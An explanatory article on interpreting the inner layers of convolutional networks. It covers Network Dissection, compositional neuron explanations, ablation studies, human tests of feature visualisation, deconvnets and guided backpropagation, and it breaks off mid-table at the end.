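# Explaining the inner layers of convolutional networks by simplification, modified architectures and text

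## How convolutional networks work and what there is to explain

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that passes an image through a series of layers to produce an answer, most often a class label such as "sparrow" or "fire engine". Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives, controlled by other numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the answers are mostly right. Anyone can then inspect every weight, but the weights don't show why the network labelled a particular bird a sparrow, or what the middle layers respond to.

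Researchers have tried to make those middle layers understandable by redesigning the network, fitting simpler models to it, and generating text that describes it. All of these approaches raise the question of whether the explanation matches what the network computes or only sounds right.

### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, with one per pixel if it is greyscale and three per pixel (red, green, blue) if it is in colour. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters or kernels, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies each of a filter's weights by the number beneath it, then sums the products and a constant called the bias. The grid of sums that one filter produces for an image is its feature map.

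Take a 5×5 image with two black columns (0) on the left and three white columns (1) on the right, and a 3×3 filter with bias 0:

```
image         filter       feature map
0 0 1 1 1     -1 0 1       3 3 0
0 0 1 1 1     -1 0 1       3 3 0
0 0 1 1 1     -1 0 1       3 3 0
0 0 1 1 1
0 0 1 1 1
```

At the leftmost position, the filter covers 0, 0, 1 in each row. Each row contributes (−1)·0 + 0·0 + 1·1 = 1, so the three rows sum to 3. One step to the right, it covers 0, 1, 1 and the sum is again 3. At the last position, it covers 1, 1, 1, the −1 and the +1 cancel, and the sum is 0. This filter responds to a vertical edge with the dark side on the left and outputs 0 on a uniform area. It needs nine weights however large the image is. A layer with a separate weight for every pairing of an input pixel and an output value would need 225 weights even for this small image.

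A convolutional layer holds many filters, and each one produces one channel of the layer's output. A filter in the next layer spans all those channels, so a 3×3 filter applied to 64 channels has 576 weights. Researchers who treat a filter as a single detector call it a unit, a neuron or a channel.

The network then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit) to each sum, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). The values 3, 3, 0 pass through unchanged. If the image is flipped, with white on the left, the same filter gives 0, −3, −3 and the ReLU turns the whole row into zeros. Pooling then shrinks a feature map by keeping one number for each block of values, either the largest (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling). Over the whole 3×3 map above, max pooling gives 3 and average pooling gives 2, and both lose the exact position of the edge.

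The receptive field of a value is the region of the input image that can affect it. After one layer of 3×3 filters, the receptive field is 3×3 pixels, and after two it is 5×5. A 2×2 pooling step between the two layers increases it to 8×8, because each step in the pooled map spans two pixels. Zhang and Zhu (2018) note in their survey of work on CNNs, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, that the region that actually drives a value is smaller than the one computed from the filter sizes.

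Towards the end, many networks have one or more fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of every input. The last of these gives one score per class, and the softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The last convolutional layer is called the top convolutional layer, and much of the work on explanation focuses on it. Some networks also have skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so that information can bypass the block.

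### The usual networks and data, and where CNNs are now

Four networks appear often in the experiments. AlexNet (2012), with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, won a large image recognition contest and led to the widespread use of deep learning in vision. VGG-16 (2014) has thirteen convolutional layers of 3×3 filters, followed by three fully connected layers. Inception (2014) applies filters of several sizes in parallel and joins their output channels. ResNet (2015) uses skip connections, which made it possible to train networks of 50 to 152 layers.

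The contest that AlexNet won used ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. Researchers usually train on a subset of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, on which people marked body parts and attributes such as wing colour. Pascal-Part adds outlines of object parts, such as a horse's head or a car's wheel, to photographs from an older benchmark.

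Several recent methods also use a vision-language model, which is trained on images together with text and can score how well a phrase fits an image or describe an image in words. CLIP is the best-known model of the scoring type. *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2024) counts it among the systems that defined the years 2017 to 2021.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, described CNNs as the state of the art in all fundamental vision tasks. Vision transformers, which relate every patch of an image to every other patch, have since replaced them in much of this work, but CNNs are still used where hardware is limited. Nguyen and Hy (2026), in *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging*, call them the most mature option for efficient local processing on clinical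 devices. They add that CNNs are weak at relating distant parts of an image, and that hybrids with transformers are meant to fix this. Xu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics*, list driving, factory automation, crop monitoring and wildlife conservation among the uses of deep learning on small devices.

The comparison is less clear on small datasets. *Comparative Analysis of Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) found that CNNs did better on chest X-rays and skin cancer, while a transformer did better on brain tumours. Transformers can also be used to train CNNs. *DINOv3* (2025) trained a transformer with 7 billion parameters, then trained small CNNs called ConvNeXts to reproduce what it had learned, for use where resources are scarce.

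### For one image, a linear function

A ReLU network is a complicated function overall, but for any one fixed image it computes a linear function of that image. Many explanation methods rely on this.

Write layer k as zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ followed by aₖ = ReLU(zₖ), where a₀ is the image x. A convolution fits this form, because sliding a filter across an image amounts to multiplying by a large matrix in which the same few weights recur. Once the image is fixed, every entry of zₖ has a definite sign. The ReLU multiplies the positive entries by 1 and the others by 0, so aₖ = Dₖzₖ, where Dₖ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. For a network with two ReLU layers and one output score y, substitution gives

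y = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = g·x + b,

with g = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and everything else collected in b. (Strictly, the constant b makes the function affine.) The other parts of a CNN do not spoil the result. Average pooling is linear, max pooling selects one entry and the image settles which, and a skip connection only adds its input. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) states the same for convolutional and residual networks in general. The score y here is the one before the softmax, which is not linear.

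A toy network with two pixels p and q makes it concrete. Let

y = 2·ReLU(q − p) + ReLU(p − q) + 1.

For the image (p, q) = (0, 1), only the first ReLU is active, so y = −2p + 2q + 1 = 3 and g = (−2, 2). For the image (1, 0), only the second is active, so y = p − q + 1 = 2 and g = (1, −1). The network's weights are the same in both cases, but g differs because different ReLUs are active.

Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe how the space of all possible images divides into convex regions with flat sides, with the same g and b throughout each region. They also point out that g is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which standard software computes in one backward pass. Listing all the regions is impractical because their number can grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

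Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that the constant b is the sum of every bias in the network, each multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to that bias. The sum has to include the hidden constants that come from batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values using averages recorded during training. In practical networks, they found that these hidden constants are often much larger than the explicit biases. An explanation that assigns credit only to pixels can therefore leave out a good part of the score.

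They also prove that no method for making heat maps, which give each input pixel one importance value, can meet two requirements for every piecewise linear function. The first is that the map stay the same throughout a linear region, so that it reflects g. The second is that the score be recoverable from the map and the image together. The two conflict because a linear function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters, while the map has only D values. The toy network shows the tension. In the image (0, 1), the pixel p contributes −2·0 = 0 to the score, yet raising p would lower the score at a rate of 2 per unit.

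The same algebra works from any inner layer onwards. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) write the class score as the sum of g times x over all positions and channels, plus b, where x stands for the feature maps of the top convolutional layer. Each product measures how much one filter at one position contributed to the prediction. The values of g change from image to image, which they attribute to signals taking different routes through the ReLUs.

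An exact account of any single prediction is therefore easy to compute. For a colour image of 224×224 pixels, it consists of the 150,528 entries of g and a constant. But it holds only near that image and does not explain why some ReLUs were active and others were not. Even this account is weaker for newer CNNs. ConvNeXt replaces the ReLU with a smooth curve. Srinivas and Fleuret's decomposition extends to such curves, but the resulting g and b are exact only at the image itself, not in a region around it.

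### Why the inner layers are hard to read

The obvious obstacle to explaining a convolutional network is its size. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet has about 50 million learned parameters in about 100 layers, each with 64 to 2,048 channels, and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations per image.

A network's size would matter less if we could describe each unit's job separately. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, explain why we can't. We can say what makes a first-layer unit respond, as with the edge filter above, because its inputs are pixels, and we can say what effect a unit in the last hidden layer has, because its output feeds the class scores directly. For units in between, both the causes and the effects are other units without labels. Each unit's effect also depends on what the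 rest of its layer is doing. And the network may reach a reliable decision by adding up a very large number of weak regularities, some true of the world and some accidents of the training set, with nothing inside the network to distinguish them. Frosst and Hinton concluded that it was wiser to stop trying to interpret the hidden units, and instead trained a soft decision tree to imitate the network.

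Single filters also often respond to a mixture of concepts. Zhang and Zhu describe filters in high layers that respond to both the head and the tail of an animal. A unit that responds strongly to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. Such a unit has no single correct name, so the label "head" would describe only part of what Zhang and Zhu's filters do.

High accuracy does not solve the problem. Zhang and Zhu report on a CNN trained to recognise facial attributes, including whether a person wears lipstick. When researchers masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, the lipstick score hardly changed. The network was relying on other parts of the face whose appearance correlated with lipstick in the training photographs, and a test set with the same correlations would not have revealed this.

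### Three routes

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sort the work on understanding CNNs into two groups. Some methods trace an output back to the image and mark the regions that determined it. Others examine how the intermediate layers represent the world in general, rather than for a particular image. Gilpin and colleagues make much the same distinction by comparing networks to ordinary software, where one can follow a program's execution or study its data structures. They add a third group, networks designed from the start to be easier to explain.

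Heat maps trace a network's output back to parts of the input image. According to the survey, they were the most widely adopted approach in 2019, partly because simplifying a network gets harder with every added layer. They show where the evidence for an output is, but not how the network used it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes heat maps of one photograph for two classes, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", that look essentially the same.

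Going further requires working with the inner layers themselves, which researchers have done in three ways. The first is to change the architecture or training to make the layers readable, for instance by adding a penalty that pushes each filter towards one object part. The second is to replace part of the network with a simpler model, such as a tree, a set of rules or a graph. The third is to produce text, either a sentence that justifies a prediction or a phrase that describes a filter. These approaches cut across the survey's grouping, since a tree can trace a single decision, while a description of a filter concerns the representation.

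They also differ on an older distinction, between post-hoc and built-in explanations. A post-hoc explanation is made for an already trained network, without changing it. A built-in explanation comes from a model whose structure is meant to be readable. Rudin argues for built-in explanations wherever the stakes are high, and denies that they necessarily reduce accuracy.

A recent case from physics supports her, within limits. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) compares a CNN that detects solitary waves in images of ultracold atoms with a model that adds up separate curves, one for each measured feature. The readable model matched and even surpassed the CNN. But it used a few features that physicists already knew to be meaningful, and nobody has such a list for telling 1,000 kinds of object apart in photographs.

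### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to reproduce the outputs of all or part of a network. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network. Fidelity is easy to measure, and papers often report it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the network computed. Fidelity does not guarantee it. Rudin's example is a model that predicts from age and criminal record whether a person will be arrested again. Because both correlate with race in the data, a surrogate that uses race could reproduce the predictions closely and still be wrong about how the model makes them. Frosst and Hinton's tree imitates the network's answers but, in their words, "works in a completely different way".

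Plausibility is how right an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote about language models, but their warnings also apply to convolutional networks. They argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

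An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though every explanation would be false. They also want claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" to be tested like any others. Since a simplified account always loses something, they want faithfulness graded by degree, for particular tasks or kinds of input. Six years later, there is still no agreed way to do this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with indirect tests whose results vary across tasks and models.

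Heat maps can be plausible but unfaithful explanations. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained CNNs to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark covered 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version, half of each in another, and none in the last. The networks trained on the uneven version learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with the class.

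All five heat map methods highlighted the watermark for every network, including those trained without watermarks, so a highlighted watermark isn't good evidence that a network uses this shortcut. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while its association with the class in training accounted for at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a plain edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

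In the maps' defence, the networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on watermarked images, so those pixels were affecting the scores. But the maps could not distinguish a disturbance from a learned shortcut, and the shortcut is what a person checking the network wants to find.

In an earlier test, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient, stayed almost the same even after all the learned weights had been replaced. Plain gradients did change, as did the maps from Grad-CAM, a method that works on the top convolutional layer.

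## Measuring which concept a filter detects

One way to find out what a filter responds to is to collect the images that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. But the answer depends on who is looking, and a large network has thousands of filters to inspect. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this inspection with a measurement that gives each filter a score that can be compared with the others.

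### Network Dissection

The method needs images in which people have already labelled what is where. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one, called Broden, with labels for more than a thousand concepts: scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure treats each filter, or unit, as if its only job were to outline one of these concepts:

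1. Pass every image through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the recorded values exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image by interpolation, and mark the pixels where it exceeds the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked pixels and the labelled pixels over the whole dataset.
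5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this is above 0.04.

If M(x) is the set of marked pixels in image x and L(x) the set of pixels labelled with the concept, then

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

with both sums running over the images. Suppose a unit is active on 50 pixels, the concept "lamp" covers 100, and the two regions share 30. Together they cover 50 + 100 − 30 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 30/120 = 0.25.

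That is a very good match by the method's standard. Two regions of 100 pixels each pass the threshold if they share only eight pixels, since the shared area divided by the combined area is 8/192, or about 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of named units but not the ranking of networks.

IoU scores are low partly because a unit marks only roughly 0.5% of all positions. A concept that covers 5% of the pixels therefore cannot score much above 0.1, even if every marked pixel falls on it, so a unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a variant of the method to a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes. They marked the top 1% of activations and used a segmentation model instead of hand-made labels. One unit had an IoU of 0.09 with aeroplanes,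 yet a threshold on its peak activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The network's training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "aeroplane".

To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's top convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, because Broden has few words for simple patterns, and 82% of the human ones. These rates cover only the units for which people had agreed on a description, 194 of 256 in the top layer.

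The method's main limitation is its fixed vocabulary. A unit that detects something missing from Broden gets a poor score or the label of a similar concept. For example, people called one AlexNet unit a "windows" detector, but the procedure labelled it "chequered". Later methods replace the fixed list with free-text descriptions of filters.

### What it found, by layer and by network

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers of AlexNet, while object and part detectors are most common in the fifth and last convolutional layer. The VGG-16 results from 2020 show a similar progression. The 512 units of its top convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts matched was highest two layers earlier, at 25.

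To compare networks, Bau and colleagues counted how many concepts had at least one matching unit in the top convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (the original Inception network) and AlexNet. Training on scenes produced more detectors than training on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves recognising several things in it. Networks trained without human labels, for instance to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since its input contained no colour.

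More accurate networks did not always contain more concept detectors. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet raised its accuracy slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Tripling the width of the top convolutional layer, in a version without the hidden fully connected layers, produced many more detectors but lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

### Whether single filters are special

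Earlier work had suggested that any random mixture of units matches some concept as well as a single unit does. If so, a match between a unit and a concept would mean little. Bau and colleagues tested this by treating the 256 units in AlexNet's top convolutional layer as the axes of a 256-dimensional space and rotating those axes at random.

Let u be the output of a lamp detector and v the output of a grass detector. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (u + v)/√2 and (v − u)/√2. The first new unit responds to both lamps and grass, and neither new unit has a simple name. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it first. In general, if r = Qf(x) is the rotated layer, the rest of the network g becomes g(Qᵀr), and the network's output is unchanged.

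After a full random rotation, the number of distinct concepts fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Training had therefore aligned concepts with individual units far more than chance would. But the rotated network is just as accurate as the original, so a network can perform equally well without units that match nameable concepts. The experiment also doesn't rule out interpretable directions that don't line up with any single unit, which sparse autoencoders are designed to find.

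### Formulas instead of single names

A single name cannot describe a polysemantic unit and can mislead even for a coherent one. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the IoU score but allowed labels to be logical formulas such as "A OR B AND NOT C". OR joins the regions of two concepts, AND keeps their overlap, and NOT excludes a region.

In the earlier example, a second concept might cover 20 pixels outside the lamps, 15 of them in the unit's active region. The formula "lamp OR second concept" then covers 120 pixels and shares 45 with the unit. The union is 50 + 120 − 45 = 125 pixels, so the IoU rises from 0.25 to 0.36.

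There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It scores each concept on its own, keeps the ten best, extends each with another concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. This can miss the best formula if the beginning of that formula is not among the ten kept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

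For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit that Network Dissection would label a "bullring" detector had an IoU of 0.05 with that concept. A ten-part formula that includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields reached 0.17, so the unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general.

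Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand. They judged 69% to be meaningful and 31% to be polysemantic, with at least some unrelated concepts in the formula. Some meaningful units had formulas that looked incoherent, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which describes a detector of vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. Others detected a narrower version of a concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". So a list of unrelated words doesn't prove that a unit is polysemantic, since the words may clumsily describe one thing.

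The mean IoU is below 0.1, so the formulas still leave most of the behaviour unexplained. Longer formulas can also fit chance patterns in the dataset more easily, and the division into meaningful and polysemantic units depends on the researchers' judgement. Testing the formulas on new images would be more convincing. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, did this with a related method on four CNN architectures and five sets of crop images. Only 27.4% of 48,013 links between a unit and a visual property were confirmed, with rates of 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones. Their vocabulary consisted of measurable image properties such as edges and texture, which may describe middle layers better than deep ones.

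### Whether nameable units matter

IoU compares a unit's output with the image but does not account for the weights that carry this output to later layers. A unit can therefore match "tree" well and contribute almost nothing to the network's answer, because the next layers may give it little weight or other units may supply the same information. Researchers test for this by ablation, setting the unit's output to zero and measuring how the network's accuracy changes.

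Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the effect of ablation with each unit's class selectivity,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its mean over all the others. A unit that averages 6 on its favourite class and 2 elsewhere has a selectivity of 4/8 = 0.5. A value of 1 means that it responds to one class only.

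Selective units were no more important than the rest. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, ablating selective units was no more harmful than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels.

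Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they ablated a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. Such losses barely change overall accuracy because each class is only one of 365. For more than half of the units in the top convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on some class by over 10%.

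With so many classes, the worst-hit one will show some loss by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions, as in the rotation experiment, which damaged single classes less than ablating units did. They confirmed that selective units matter less for overall accuracy, but found that these units matter more for the class that suffers most. Damage to that class was less closely linked to a unit's IoU with a concept than to its class selectivity, so the evidence for nameable units is weaker than the bed example suggests.

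Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the top convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier by how much each mattered for telling ski resorts from other scenes. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them reduced accuracy on this two-way task from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing. When only those 20 remained, accuracy was still 77.7%. The pattern held on average across all 365 classes. Units important to many classes also had higher IoU scores than units important to one class or none, which were harder to name.

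These results show that some nameable units contribute to a trained network's performance, but not that the network needed such units to learn the task. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this point about all single-unit ablation, and adds that redundancy between units can hide the importance of any one of them. Ablation results also depend on the value that replaces a unit's activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero.

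### Whether people can predict a unit's response

Someone who understands what a unit detects should be able to predict how it will respond to a new image. A series of experiments tested this with two common aids: photographs that activate the unit strongly, and feature visualisation, which starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to produce a synthetic image that activates the unit as much as possible.

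Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants nine images that activate a unit of GoogLeNet strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit more. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images and 92% of the time when they were photographs, which the researchers included only as a baseline. Without examples, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating example, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and about 64% with a synthetic image.

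*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) offers a possible reason for the difference. For the last layer of GoogLeNet, synthetic images take very different paths from natural ones through most of the network. A synthetic image may therefore show what can activate a unit very strongly without showing what normally activates it.

Defenders of feature visualisation had argued that it isolates the feature that causes a unit to respond, which is hard to identify from photographs of dogs because eyes and faces always appear together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed crowd workers two copies of a photograph, each with a different square patch covered, and asked which copy activated the unit more. Workers chose correctly 67% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no examples, a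 small gain for a method meant to reveal causes. Accuracy with other kinds of example was 66% to 67%.

Larger and newer networks were no easier to interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images. With example photographs, people scored around 80% for every network. They scored lower for ConvNeXt and a vision transformer than for GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

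Even 80% accuracy overstates how well people understood the units, because the two photographs came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers drew the two photographs from just inside those extremes, at the 99th percentile, and accuracy dropped sharply with example photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. Network Dissection relies on a similar extreme, the top 0.5% of activations, so its names may also describe little of a unit's ordinary behaviour.

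Testing every unit of GoogLeNet this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore developed an automatic score that correlates well with the human results in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024).

### Units that respond to what is missing

Strong activations also don't show what inhibits a unit. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. This requires only a negative weight on a detector of the concept and something else that activates the unit when the concept is missing.

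For example, suppose a unit computes z = 2a − 3b and then applies the ReLU, where a is 1 if the image contains black-and-white fur and b is 1 if it contains the snout of another breed. Fur alone gives 2, while fur with the wrong snout gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The images that activate this unit most all contain the fur and none contain the snout, so anyone who looks only at them will call it a fur detector. Looking at images with an output of 0 doesn't help either, because an empty sky also gives 0. The wrong snout and the sky differ only before the ReLU, where the snout alone gives −3 and the sky gives 0.

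Hesse and colleagues therefore searched for the image patches with the lowest values before the ReLU. To test whether these patches suppress a unit, they pasted one into a random corner of each of the 100 photographs that activated the unit most. The table gives the mean activation over the units of the last layer before the classifier.

| Patch added | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
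| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

A random patch made little difference, so damage to the photograph does not by itself explain the drop in the last row. Patches chosen from the NOT terms of Mu and Andreas's formulas had no more effect than random ones. A NOT term means that a unit's active region does not overlap with a concept, which can be true even if the concept does not suppress the unit's activation.

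In ResNet-50, several units that respond to one class were suppressed by parts of objects from a similar class. One unit important for recognising Border Collies responded less when parts of a Leonberger, another large dog, were present. Hesse and colleagues illustrate this pattern with three units but do not measure how common it is.

A correction that ignores what a network infers from a feature's absence can leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant case did. A standard remedy penalises the network during training if a heat map for the correct class highlights the patch. This raised accuracy on images without patches from 51% to 77%. But when the patches appeared beside malignant lesions instead, the network recognised only 17% of those lesions, because it had learned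 to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Also penalising the patch's negative influence on the "malignant" score raised the two figures to 81% and 43%. A network trained on unbiased data also reaches 81%, but the 43% shows that the patch still caused many errors.

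## Simpler architectures that show where the evidence lies in the image

Network Dissection describes what a filter responds to across a whole dataset, but not which parts of a particular image produced a response or led the network to its answer. Several groups have tried to show this by projecting a network's responses back onto the image, and some simplified the network first to make the projection more exact.

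### Sending a response back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, attached a second network to a trained CNN that runs its layers in reverse. This deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, learns nothing itself and reuses the CNN's filters. It works as follows:

1. Pass an image through the CNN, choose one activation in one feature map, and set all the others in that layer to zero.
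2. Unpool. On the way up, the CNN records which position in each max-pooling block held the largest value. These records are called switches. The deconvnet puts each value back in the recorded place and fills the rest of the block with zeros.
3. Rectify. Apply the ReLU to the result.
4. Filter. Apply the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally, which is known as transposing them. If a filter multiplied a value by some weight on the way up, the transposed filter sends the signal back to the same place with the same weight.
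5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each lower layer until the signal reaches the pixels.

For example, the block [[1, 5], [2, 0]] pools to 5, and the switch records "top right". If a signal of 3 later reaches this block, unpooling gives [[0, 3], [0, 0]].

Zeiler and Fergus applied this to a network much like AlexNet and looked at the nine strongest activations of each feature map. Layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as meshes, and to printed text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with maps that responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 responded to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The images that most activated one layer-5 map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed grass in the background of each.

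The pictures also led to a better network. AlexNet's first layer had many filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between, and its second layer showed artefacts caused by the first layer's large stride (the number of pixels a filter moves at each step). Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The top-5 error on ImageNet fell from 18.1% to 16.5%; this is the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five best guesses. Part of the gain may have come from connections they had also added in the middle layers, which AlexNet lacked.

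To check the projections, they slid a grey square across three photographs. When the square covered the structure shown in a feature map's projection, that map's activity dropped sharply. The same experiment showed why the projection of one strong feature map doesn't explain a prediction. In a photograph of a car, the strongest map in layer 5 responded to text on the bodywork, but the class score depended most on the wheel.

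### A network made only of convolutions

The deconvnet needs the switches to pass signals back through max pooling. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) asked whether a network needs max pooling. Pooling shrinks the feature maps, among other things, but a convolution with a stride of 2 also does this because it computes a value only at every second position. Unlike pooling, the convolution has learned weights and mixes channels.

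They compared four versions of a small network on CIFAR-10:

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| With max pooling | 9.74% |
| Pooling removed, stride of the layer before it increased | 10.19% |
| Pooling replaced by a convolution with stride 2 | 9.08% |
| Pooling kept, extra convolution added before it | 9.31% |

The third version, the all-convolutional network, did slightly better than the fourth, which has about as many weights, so removing max pooling did not hurt performance. The network also replaces the fully connected layers with 1×1 convolutions, which compute class scores at every position, and then averages the scores. On ImageNet, a larger version had a top-1 error of 41.2%, close to AlexNet's 40.7%, with about a sixth of the weights. In their survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues mistakenly write that max pooling can replace convolutions with a large stride, when it is these convolutions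 that replace max pooling.

Without max pooling there are no switches, so the deconvnet can run without an input image. This produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognisable structure for higher ones. Springenberg and colleagues attribute the failure to the higher units' tolerance of variation. No single pattern represents everything that activates such a unit, so a useful picture has to start from a particular image.

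Their solution, guided backpropagation, combines the deconvnet with the ordinary gradient. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that these two methods differ only at the ReLU. The gradient passes a signal down if the ReLU's input was positive on the way up. The deconvnet ignores that input and passes the signal down if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both, as in this example with four values:

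| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
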